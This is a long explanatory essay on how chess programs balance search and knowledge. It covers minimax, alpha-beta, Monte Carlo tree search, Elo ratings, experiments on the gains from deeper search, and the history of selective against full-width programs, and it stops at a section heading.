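# Search, knowledge and playing strength in chess, and what they show about the value of intelligence in bounded domains

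## What do search and knowledge mean in a chess program?

Nearly all chess programs combine search with knowledge. Search means working out the consequences of a move by examining the positions it leads to. Knowledge is whatever lets a program judge a position or a move without looking further ahead. A programmer can write it as a rule, such as that a rook is worth five pawns, or a neural network can learn it from millions of positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a program built around fast search. AlphaZero, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, is the standard example of a program that learned its knowledge by playing against itself.

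Chess teachers also disagree about search and knowledge. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) contrasts the author Jeremy Silman, who teaches players to judge a position by its features before looking for a move, with Willy Hendriks, who tells them to try out moves at once. Klein calls this a pseudo-debate, because a player obviously needs both. That is true, but it leaves open how much of each a player needs, and when calculating many moves ahead works better than knowing which positions are good.

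A second question is how much of an advantage a player gains by both searching better and knowing more, and what that advantage can make up for. Chess allows an unusually clean test because the stronger player can start without a queen or a rook, which is called giving odds. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used such games to ask whether a very intelligent AI would necessarily win against a humanity with far more resources. Whether chess can help answer that question depends first on what kind of activity chess is.

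### A bounded domain

Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, thought chess was an ideal starting point for work on thinking machines. The first reason he gave in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) was that the problem is "sharply defined", both in the moves it allows and in its goal, checkmate. Such sharp definition is most of what makes a domain bounded, meaning that the activity has fixed rules and a closed list of legal actions, and nothing outside the rules counts.

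Chess is bounded in the full sense only in the form that Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, calls "logical" chess, a thought experiment in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces when nobody is looking. *Rich domain*, a companion entry in the same AI safety wiki, describes the opposite case. A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, if we cannot search through all the best strategies and also cannot easily use its known mechanics to rule out some event. The entry places examples on a spectrum from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to the human brain, the Internet and the real world.

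Chess is bounded, but it is too large to search completely. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. A game of 40 moves then has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences. A machine that examined one sequence every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

### Looking ahead

Chess involves no chance or hidden information. Shannon noted, drawing on the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that every position therefore has a definite game-theoretic value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The theorem gives no practical way to find out which, so a program has to approximate the value, and it starts by looking ahead at possible moves.

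In a small example of Shannon's, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the tree ends in nine positions. One move by one player is a ply, which makes this a two-ply search. A scoring rule gives each end position a number, higher if White stands better. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. The three White moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Programmers call this procedure minimax. A third ply would add White's answers to each reply. The program would then give each Black reply the score of White's best answer, give each White first move the score of Black's best reply, and play the first move with the highest score.

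Minimax examines more positions than it needs to. Suppose the program has examined all three replies to the first move and found that this move guarantees White +1. It turns to the second move and happens to look first at the reply that leads to −7. It can now reject the second move, because the other two replies cannot raise its value above −7 and White already has a move that guarantees +1. It can reject the third move after one reply in the same way, so it examines five positions instead of nine.

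This shortcut is called alpha-beta search, and it always gives the same value as full minimax. It is named for two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. The program abandons a line once its value can no longer fall between them. The number of positions it can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had started with the move worth −7, then tried the one worth −6 and left the good move for last, it would have had to examine all nine positions.

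Plaat (1996), in *Research Re*, a doctoral thesis on game-tree search, sets out the arithmetic. If every position offers w moves and the search goes d plies deep, full minimax ends in w^d positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta search needs only

w^⌊d/2⌋ + w^⌈d/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 down and up. The reason is that a proof of what White can achieve needs only one good move at each of White's turns, though it must cover every reply by Black. A proof of what Black can prevent needs every White move but only one Black reply to each. In either proof only half of the plies branch. The two proofs share one end position, hence the −1. For Shannon's little tree the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1, the five positions counted above. For chess, with 35 moves per position, the numbers grow like this:

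| Plies | End positions, full search | End positions, alpha-beta with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | about 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | about 3 million |
| 10 | about 2.8 quadrillion | about 105 million |

At six plies, a full search evaluates more than 21,000 times as many positions as a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search. Plaat imagines a machine that evaluates a million positions per second, which was fast for its time, and must play 40 moves in two hours. It can evaluate about 180 million positions per move. A full search would run out of time during the sixth ply, while a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search could finish ten.

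No real program orders moves perfectly. That would require trying the best move first in every position where a cut depends on it, and a program that could do that would hardly need to search. Programs instead guess which moves are best, for instance by trying captures early or starting with the move that came out best in a shallower search, so their node counts fall between the two columns of the table. Knowledge therefore affects how many positions a program must search, and better guesses about which moves are good let it search deeper on the same machine.

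### Scoring a position

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a program to search to the end of the game, where the rules determine the score. A chess program usually has to stop before the end and score an unfinished position, using a component called the evaluation function.

Shannon's sample evaluation function gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of pawn that are hard to defend) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king gets 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's. Shannon called the half-point and tenth-of-a-point weights rough estimates, and said that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity". Later hand-written evaluation functions were much larger. David, Netanyahu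 and Wolf (2016), in *DeepChess*, put the number of properties in a good one at hundreds or even thousands. The output is still a single score, such as near 0 for a drawish position, +2 if White is two pawns up, or around −5 if Black has an extra rook.

An evaluation function can badly misjudge a position when it is used without search. Klein wrote a simple one that adds up the values of the pieces and gives a bonus for central squares, so that a knight, normally worth 310 hundredths of a pawn, counts 330 on the square e4. He then applied it to a position in which White can give checkmate on the next move, which a one-ply search would have found. The function gave a score of −55, about half a pawn in Black's favour, because Black had more pieces near the centre.

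Exchanges cause the same problem. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces misleadingly puts White a queen ahead. Shannon concluded that a program should evaluate only quiet positions, in which no exchange is under way, and that the evaluation function should deal with advantages that last longer than the lines the program can calculate. It should count a weak pawn, for example, but leave forks and discovered checks to search, which handles them better.

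According to Plaat, the evaluation function has to collapse part of the look-ahead into a single number. A player who knows that an isolated pawn is weak can skip the long calculation in which the pawn eventually falls. On this view, knowledge is a kind of stored search. It takes little computation to use and is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong in a given position.

### All moves, or only the plausible ones

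A programmer who has a way to look ahead and a way to score positions must still decide which moves the program will examine. Shannon described two strategies. A Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. A Type B program considers only the moves that seem worth examining, and follows forcing lines until the position becomes quiet.

Shannon thought Type A was a poor strategy. Searching three moves ahead for each side required about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond each. The program would still play weakly because it would stop its analysis in the middle of an exchange. Strong human players searched far more selectively. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while studying a position, and in the case that Shannon reproduced, the master examined 16 lines of play and a total of 44 positions.

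Type B therefore needs two further pieces of knowledge. The first is a test for whether a position is quiet, meaning that neither side is in danger of losing a piece to an immediate capture. Shannon proposed following each line until it reached a quiet position, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. The second is a rating of how much attention each move deserves, which is high for checks, captures and attacks, medium for defensive moves and low for the rest. The standard becomes stricter as the program searches deeper. This rating is risky because a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it looks like a blunder, but Shannon warned that "frequently such moves are actually very strong", so a program that filters them out will miss some of the best moves.

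Shannon wrote before anyone had published alpha-beta search, which considerably reduces the number of positions a Type A program has to examine. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made Type A programs stronger. Most programs since then have stayed closer to Type A, with some selectivity added.

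### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search revived Type B's idea of concentrating effort on the most promising moves, though in a different form. Alpha-beta search works through the tree branch by branch, while Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree one position at a time, wherever the prospects look best so far. In AlphaZero's version, a neural network supplies all the knowledge through two outputs. The policy gives every legal move a probability before any search, and the value, a learned evaluation function, estimates how the game will end.

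*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small program that follows this pattern. To choose a move, the program repeats the following round hundreds or thousands of times.

1. Starting from the position on the board, it picks the move with the highest selection score (given below), goes to the resulting position, picks again, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
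2. The network evaluates the new position. The value is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so it lies between −1 and +1. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result.
3. The program carries this value back along the path. Each move on the path gets one more visit and an updated average, and the sign flips at every ply, because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

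At the end it normally plays the move with the most visits. The selection score of a move a in a position s is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P(s,a) is the probability from the policy, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move and N(s) is the number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Braun uses 1.5. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

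Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. With invented numbers, suppose the policy gives this move a probability of 0.6 and a safer move 0.2. After 100 visits to the position, the pawn-winning move has had 79 visits, and its average value has fallen to 0.05 because the search found the reply. The safer move has had 14 visits and averages 0.15. The first move now scores 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/80, or about 0.16. The second scores 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/15, or 0.35, so the search begins to overrule the policy and visits the safer move next.

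The policy does the job of Shannon's filter for plausible moves, but a Type B filter never returns to a move it has rejected. With the policy, the search eventually tries every move that has a nonzero probability, because the second term keeps growing while the move goes unvisited.

Averaging can work in chess if the search makes enough visits. Suppose nine replies are harmless and the tenth wins the player's queen. Minimax scores the position as the loss of a queen, whereas a plain average over all ten replies makes it look fairly safe. David and colleagues gave essentially this reason in 2016 for calling Monte Carlo search "not applicable to chess", but that was too strong. The selection formula also chooses the opponent's moves, so once the search has noticed the tenth reply, it visits that reply more often and the average moves towards the minimax value. With 100,000 visits per move,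 Braun's program scored 53% over 100 games against Stockfish 13, a leading alpha-beta program, limited to 200,000 positions per move.

### Measuring strength

Comparisons like that one need a common scale. Chess uses the one devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

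E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A gap of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.562), or 0.64: the stronger player should collect about 64 points from 100 games. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten. The formula also works in reverse, so a player who scores 75% is performing about 191 points above the opposition.

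An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player who scores 64 points from 100 games might have 64 wins and 36 losses, or 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses. The difference matters most when the rating gap is very large. titotal, who puts himself at about 1100, calculates that he has a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen (2853) and a 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish 14 (an estimated 3549). The formula gives those figures, but as expected scores, and one draw every 12,000 games would produce the first without any wins. He calls such estimates crude for very large gaps, and nobody has played the games needed to check them.

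One also cannot compare ratings from different lists directly. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every player's rating in a pool would not change its predictions. Each pool's zero point is therefore a convention, and only games between members of two pools can link their scales. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people who play over the board. Lichess, a free website, rates online games, with separate ratings for different speeds, and engine lists rate programs that mostly play one another. For example, titotal is rated 1200 in Lichess blitz and 1600 in the slower Lichess rapid, and an online calculator converts these ratings to roughly 1100 on the FIDE scale.

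A program's rating can vary with its opponent, even within one carefully built scale. Braun tested his program, at 100 searches per move, against two versions of Stockfish that differed only in how many positions they could examine. It rated 2,328 against the weaker version and 2,456 against the stronger one, and the margins of error do not overlap. A difference of about 100 points between programs rated against different opponents may therefore not mean much.

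### One ingredient in place of the other

In extreme cases a player needs almost no search, or no evaluation. Nim is an example of the first. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon cited Nim as a game with a simple and perfect evaluation function. To evaluate a position, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move has lost. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column contains a single one, so the player to move can win. A program needs to search only one ply, however large the piles, because it can apply the test after each legal move and play one that leaves every column even. Here it has twelve moves to try, and the winning one is to take two matches from the pile of three.

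A perfect policy would not need to search even that ply. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing the right move for every chess position but dropped the idea because it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

The other extreme is to search every line to the end of the game, which needs no judgement because the rules determine the result. Shannon described a game between two players who could do this. They draw for colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them resigns or they agree a draw.

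Real programs fall between these extremes, and in them the trade-off between search and knowledge can be measured. David and colleagues built DeepChess by replacing the hand-tuned evaluation function of a strong program called Falcon with a neural network. The network judged positions better but took four times as long. At equal thinking time, DeepChess scored 51.5 to 48.5 against Falcon over 100 games, too close to show which was stronger. Given four times as long, enough to search about as much as Falcon, it won by 63.5 to 36.5, a gap of 96 Elo points. The better knowledge was worth roughly that much, but at equal time the slower search cancelled nearly all of the gain.

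## How much strength does more computing buy?

Whether a program should give up search for better knowledge, as DeepChess did, depends on how much playing strength extra search adds. The simplest way to measure this is to have a program play a copy of itself that searches deeper. Both have the same knowledge, so the score measures how much the extra search helps, at least against that opponent.

### The first matches

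Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran the first such matches with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the design. In 1982 Thompson had versions of Belle that searched between 3 and 8 plies each play 20 games against the version one ply deeper. The extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, which means the deeper version scored about 80% of the points. A year later Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon had all the versions from 4 to 9 plies play one another, 300 games in total, and measured a gain of 217 points per ply.

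This surprised people. Almost everyone had expected the benefit of extra search to taper off, and Belle's strength rose nearly in a straight line.

Each extra ply, however, multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about 5.9 on average (the square root of 35), assuming 35 moves per position and perfect move ordering. That is a little over two and a half doublings of computing. At that rate, Belle gained about 96 points per doubling in the first experiment and 85 in the second. Belle's move ordering was not perfect, so each ply probably took more computing than this and each doubling added somewhat fewer points.

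Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next 15 years. Some compared search depths, while others gave one side twice the time or twice the processors.

| Year | Program | Games in all | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 100 | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 300 | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech | 1,056, with Lotech | 16 | 195 per ply |
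| 1990 | Lotech | 1,056, with Hitech | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | 80 | about 200 per ply |

Lotech was Hitech with some of its chess knowledge taken out. It gained more from each ply than Hitech did, as one would expect if search can make up for missing knowledge. But 16 games per match are far too few to establish a difference of 37 points.

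Heinz objected that the error margins in all of these experiments were too wide. If one side scores 15 points from 20 games, its estimated advantage is 191 Elo points, but by the formula Heinz used for his error margins, the true advantage could be anything from about 40 to about 480. With margins that wide, the gain from each extra ply could easily be declining steadily without the results showing it. The early results therefore show that deeper search helps a great deal, but not whether the gain per ply is constant.

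### Returns that fall

Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and played seven matches between versions whose search depths differed by one ply, with 14,650 games in all. To check the opening book, he first had the 8-ply version play 2,500 games against itself. White scored 51.4%, so the openings were fair enough. The depths are nominal, because both sides could still search forcing lines deeper and cut unpromising ones short, as Fritz normally does.

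Searching a sixth ply added 159 Elo points, and a seventh added 169. The gain then fell with each further ply, to 137, 118, 112, 101 and finally 84 for the twelfth. Heinz's 95% intervals for the last four gains lie entirely below those for the first two, so the decline is real, though he could not determine its exact shape.

Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a thread on a computer chess forum, measured doublings directly. He played the program Houdini 3 against a copy that could examine twice as many positions per move. He began with 4,000 positions against 2,000 and ended, 12 doublings later, with 16.4 million against 8.2 million. The smaller budgets got about 5,000 games each. The largest got 1,000, and that match alone took three days. Five of the 13 matches show the pattern:

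| Positions per move | Won by the larger budget | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 v 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 |
| 1.0 million v 0.5 million | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 |
| 4.1 million v 2.0 million | 31% | 61% | 9% | 79 |
| 16.4 million v 8.2 million | 26% | 67% | 7% | 68 |

As a rule of thumb, Laskos put the gain from a doubling at

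18,100 / (ln N)²

where N is the smaller of the two budgets and ln is the natural logarithm. For 8.2 million positions this gives 71 points, close to the 68 he measured. The formula falls slowly. The gain would not drop to half of 71 until the program was examining about six billion positions per move.

Laskos also estimated the total gain from unlimited search. He fitted a slightly different curve to his results, added up the gains from all further doublings, and concluded that Houdini would end up about 1,700 points above its rating at normal tournament speed. One more match lowered this to 1,640. Another forum member did the same calculation with the rule of thumb and got roughly 1,400. Laskos answered that the rule fails for very large amounts of search, which is fair, but his own curve has no data there either. His experiment measured the gains from 13 doublings well but provides little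 evidence about further ones.

Engines have since become much stronger. In a later thread on the same forum, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), Uri Blass wrote that doubling the speed used to add about 70 points and now adds almost nothing for the top engines. This is one person's impression. The measurements described here also point to diminishing gains, but none shows a decline this large.

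### One network at five budgets

All of these programs used alpha-beta search. In 2026, Braun measured the gain in strength from more computing for Monte Carlo tree search, using one trained network and five search budgets. At the lowest budget, the program did no search and chose moves using only the network's policy. The opponent was always Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The last column converts each tenfold increase into about 3.3 doublings.

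| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 points to the strength of an unchanged network, half of them from the first 100 searches. Braun estimates that even the largest search budget took less than five seconds per move on a single graphics card. Braun also trained a much smaller network to imitate this one. It gained 176 points from the last tenfold increase in the search budget, so it too was still improving.

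The individual gains in the table are less certain than they look. Each match had only 100 games, so every rating has a margin of error of about 50 points either way. The last gain of 137 points could really be 70 or 200. The table also uses only the closer of Braun's two matches at each budget. With the other opponents, the three tenfold increases add 495, 245 and 179 points, or about 149, 74 and 54 per doubling. The returns fall in both sets, though more gently in the second.

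Parallel search also complicates the comparison. The program examined one position at a time at 100 and 1,000 searches, but four at once at 10,000 and sixteen at 100,000, to keep the graphics card busy. When it examines positions in parallel, it has to choose each one before it has the results from the others, so it spends some of its effort on worse choices. This probably made the program a little weaker at the two largest budgets, which may account for part of the decline in the table.

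Braun's matches also place Stockfish 13, which uses alpha-beta search, on the same scale. The scores and ratings imply a rating of about 3,100 for Stockfish with 100,000 positions per move and about 3,230 with 200,000. Doubling the positions therefore added about 130 points to Stockfish's rating, whereas doubling the searches added about 41 to the network's at a similar strength. The two programs were at very different points on their own curves of strength against computing, and one of the network's searches is not the same amount of work as one of Stockfish's positions. Even so, a program's rating alone does not show how much it would gain from a faster machine.

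### Why each doubling buys less

The exponential growth of the tree of moves does not quite explain why each doubling of computing adds less strength, although this is a common explanation and one of the replies to Laskos gave it. Exponential growth explains why programmers count in doublings. If every ply multiplies the work by about six, a doubling adds roughly 0.4 of a ply, whether the program is searching 6 plies or 16. Doublings would therefore keep their value if plies did, so what needs explaining is why each extra ply adds less strength.

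Extra search adds less strength at greater depths partly because more games are drawn. It helps only if it finds a better move and that move changes the result, and strong players make fewer mistakes that affect it. In Heinz's matches, the deeper-searching version won 56% of its games at 6 plies against 5, but only 36% at 12 against 11. Draws rose from 31% to 52%, while its losses stayed at around 11% throughout. Houdini's results followed the same pattern, with losses always between 7% and 10%.

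The last four Houdini matches show this especially clearly. In each, the side with the larger budget won about four games for every one it lost. Over the four matches, draws rose from 57% to 67% and the gain fell from 93 points to 68. The gain shrank because fewer games had a winner, although the side with the larger budget was still about as likely to win those that did.

In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tested how often searching deeper changes a program's choice of move. They had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded how often each additional ply changed its choice to a new move. The rate hardly fell between 9 and 14 plies, staying at around 15 to 17%, although one might expect such changes to become less frequent with depth. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his own program DarkThought, down to 16 plies.

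These results rule out the simplest version of the idea, at least for Crafty and DarkThought. Both programs were still changing their choice of move about one time in six or seven at depths where Fritz was already gaining less from each ply. The likely reason is that late changes matter less, because switching from one good move to a very slightly better one gains little. But the evidence comes from three different programs, and counting changes does not show how much each change improved play.

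Belle and its successors showed so little decline partly because they played a small number of games. Andreas Junghanns and his colleagues, who ran the matches with The Turk, suggested that falling returns were also hidden because the programs of the time made so many errors and played such long games against themselves. A version that searches deeper and misses one chance to gain an advantage will soon get another if its opponent keeps making mistakes. Heinz doubted that their evidence would survive a proper statistical test, but his own results are at least consistent with their suggestion, since the decline appeared in a stronger program searching deeper.

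### Why self-play exaggerates the gain

Nearly all the figures so far, apart from Braun's, come from programs that played against themselves, and such matches tend to exaggerate differences in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports that Stockfish 13 stood 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones, but 379 points above it on the CCRL list, which rates engines from games against many different programs. The newer version's expected score against the older one is 97% with a gap of 631 points and 90% with a gap of 379.

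The likely cause is that two versions of a program share most of their weaknesses. If both underestimate the same kind of attack on the king, neither will launch it, so the weakness won't affect a match between them and the result will depend on their difference in search depth. A program from another team might launch the attack and beat both. The deeper version's opponent is also unusually predictable, because both evaluate positions in the same way and the deeper search covers nearly everything the shallower one does, plus a little more.

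It is less clear how much this inflates the results for depth. Stockfish 3 and 13 differ in knowledge as well as search, so we cannot simply shrink the gains for Belle or Houdini by the same proportion.

Laskos's 13 gains sum to 2,066 points, but that total comes from comparisons between neighbouring budgets, not from a match between the largest and the smallest. Blass, in the same thread, suspected that a program would lose to a copy with four times its budget by less than two separate doublings suggest. Laskos expected the opposite, if there was any difference.

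Braun's network played Stockfish instead of itself, which avoids shared weaknesses. But its ratings depend on a single family of opponents and on a published table of Stockfish's strength at each limit, so any error in that table affects the results.

### Faster machines or better programs

Chess programs have improved because computers became faster and because programmers wrote better software. An experimenter can separate the two effects by holding the hardware or the software fixed and changing the other.

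hippke's earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), keeps the software fixed. It takes Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs without a neural network, and limits its search to what older computers could have managed. hippke calibrated the slowed versions by playing them against one another and against older engines. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on a computer of 2019. It fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at a speed that an ordinary 486 desktop processor had already reached in 1994. Deep Blue had needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov three years after that.

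The 2019 machine was about 1,500 times as fast as the 486 by hippke's estimates, so the 550-point gain took ten and a half doublings of speed, an average of 52 points per doubling. The dates could be off by two years, and hippke gave the slow versions as much memory as the fast ones, which favors the 486. Even so, the result means that desktop computers of Deep Blue's time were fast enough to beat Kasparov but lacked the software.

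In the 2021 post, hippke took up the reverse question, how much new hardware improves old software, by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over those years. Running Stockfish 3 eight times as fast closed 189 points of the rating gap between the two versions. That is 50% of the gap on the CCRL list, or 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hippke credits hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress and software with the rest. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

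A longer interval gives a different split between hardware and software. hippke took Rebel 6, a program rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, and played it against Stockfish 13 with both running on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. This implies a gap of 941 points, give or take 63, and puts Rebel at 2,689 on the server. About 200 times as much computing therefore added 274 points, which is 23% of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server.

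The 23% is a rough estimate. The error margin alone gives a range of about 17 to 28%. The calculation also subtracts a rating on a 1996 list from one on a modern list, and the two lists may not have the same zero point.

hippke explains the lower share by diminishing returns. Each further doubling of speed adds less to an old program, so over a long enough period hardware's share in Elo points has to shrink. That is right, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the unit. One can instead ask how much faster hardware the better software was worth. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computing to match Stockfish 13, which is five doublings, against the three that hardware supplied. Stockfish 13 matched Rebel with about one eight-hundredth of the thinking time, nearly ten doublings, against rather more than seven and a half from hardware. Counted in this way, hardware's share is about 38%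 over the shorter period and 44% over the longer one, and it no longer shrinks.

The software's improvement can be measured in Elo points, as the strength the programs gained, or in doublings, as the computing that the better software saved, and neither unit is the correct one. The figure in doublings depends on which program the experimenter adjusts. The factor of 800 comes from slowing Stockfish down. Speeding Rebel up until it matched Stockfish at full speed would probably take a far larger factor, because each doubling would add less to Rebel's strength than the one before.

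Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, describes a match arranged after two strong players had argued that all real progress in the previous ten years came from faster computers. The new program, Komodo 8, ran on a smartphone, while a top engine from 2006 ran on a desktop computer 50 times as fast. Silver took the result as proof that the programs had improved, and thought they might have improved faster than the hardware. The publisher, ChessBase, was also selling Komodo, so this was partly an advertisement. But a factor of 50 for eight years of software is not far from the 32 that hippke found for a later period of the same length.

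All of these tests assume that any program can run on any machine, which is less true of programs that rely on neural networks. hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and found that on a 200-megahertz Pentium it needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. Some older machines could not run the larger networks. For such programs, part of the improvement in software was possible only because hardware had improved first, so that part cannot be credited to software or hardware alone when dividing the gains into percentages.

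## Why did fast search beat hand-written chess knowledge?

In the 1970s and 1980s, an extra ply of search added around 200 Elo points to a chess program, and a programmer could gain that ply by moving to a machine about six times as fast. Good chess knowledge was harder to get, because strong players often cannot explain how they judge a position. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder. When Shredder made a bad move in certain positions, he asked a strong player what was wrong with it so that he could write a fix, and the player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

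Around 1970, many researchers still expected programs with hand-written chess knowledge to beat those that relied on fast search. Programs hardly improved against human players between 1968 and 1973, which suggested that searching with a simple evaluation function had nearly reached its limit. Masters examined only a few dozen positions before each move, so it seemed natural to write programs that did the same.

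### Programs that examined only a few moves

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, spent years on a program of this kind called Pioneer. It first looked for an enemy piece worth attacking, a piece of its own that could reach it, and the route between them. It then added the pieces on both sides that could help or hinder the attack along that route, and searched only the moves of pieces in such groups. This let it follow a plan many moves deep while looking at very few positions. Pioneer solved a few composed problems but never played a complete game.

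PARADISE, which David Wilkins wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s, used about 200 hand-written rules. Each rule recognised a pattern, such as an enemy piece with no safe square to move to, and suggested a plan for exploiting it. The program then searched to check whether the plan worked. It found some very deep combinations with trees of only tens or hundreds of positions. But Wilkins built it for positions that contained a winning combination. Most positions in real games have none, and PARADISE was also slow.

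In theory, selective search can look much further ahead than full-width search, which examines every legal move. Suppose each position has 35 legal moves and a selective program keeps only the 7 most promising. With perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by √7, or about 2.6, for the selective program and by √35, or about 5.9, for the full-width program. The selective program can therefore search 11 plies with the number of positions that the full-width program needs for 6.

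The filter has to be right nearly every time, because discarding one necessary move can lose a game that the program otherwise played well. If the filter keeps a necessary move 99 times out of 100, and a game contains 40 positions in which only one move is good enough, the program has about a one in three chance of discarding at least one of those moves. Few games have that many critical positions, but a selective program also uses its filter inside the search, where it may discard the opponent's best reply and so choose a losing move. As Shannon had warned, a filter is most likely to discard strong moves that look like blunders.

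### Examining every move

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote the most successful American chess programs of the 1970s. Their first programs examined only selected moves. In 1973, largely for practical reasons, they replaced them with Chess 4.0, which examined every move. The old program spent much of its time deciding which moves to skip, while alpha-beta search skips most of the tree with very little computation and without changing the result. The new program was also simpler, and Slate and Atkin no longer had to work out why their filter had rejected an obvious move.

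The results did not favour the new approach at once. At the first computer world championship, held in Stockholm in 1974, the favourite, Chess 4.0, lost to Chaos, a selective program, and the Soviet program Kaissa won the event (Marsland, 1991, *Computer Chess and Search*). Chess 4.6, a later version with a faster computer and three more years of development, won the next championship in 1977. In 1978 its successor played the Scottish master David Levy, who had bet ten years earlier that no program would beat him by then. Levy won the match and the bet, but the lecture *Chess and Informatics* notes that he also lost a game, the first that any master had lost to a computer.

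Thompson and Condon's machine Belle took full-width search further. It used special circuits to track and evaluate the position, which other programs did in software. At the 1980 world championship, Belle tied for first place with Chaos, by then one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge. This evidence is thin because the two programs had tied in the tournament and differed in many other ways. Belle later earned a US master rating, in 1983.

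Cray Blitz is a better test because a single program used selective search and then gave it up. It began as Blitz, which evaluated moves quickly and discarded some in every position. According to Marsland, the time this saved was often not worth the risk. When its programmers gained access to a Cray supercomputer, they stopped discarding moves this way but kept most of the program's chess knowledge, even though it was slow to compute. Cray Blitz won the 1983 World Computer Chess Championship. The faster computer was part of the reason, but the case also shows that programmers could stop using knowledge to discard moves and still use it to score positions, where a mistake is usually less serious.

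Selective search did not disappear immediately. Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, had its best result in the same 1983 championship, where it tied for second place. But speed helped almost every program. Marsland and Björnsson observe that a large increase in search speed considerably strengthened even the simplest chess programs, and that programs with only elementary knowledge could play reasonably well.

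### Knowledge in the hardware

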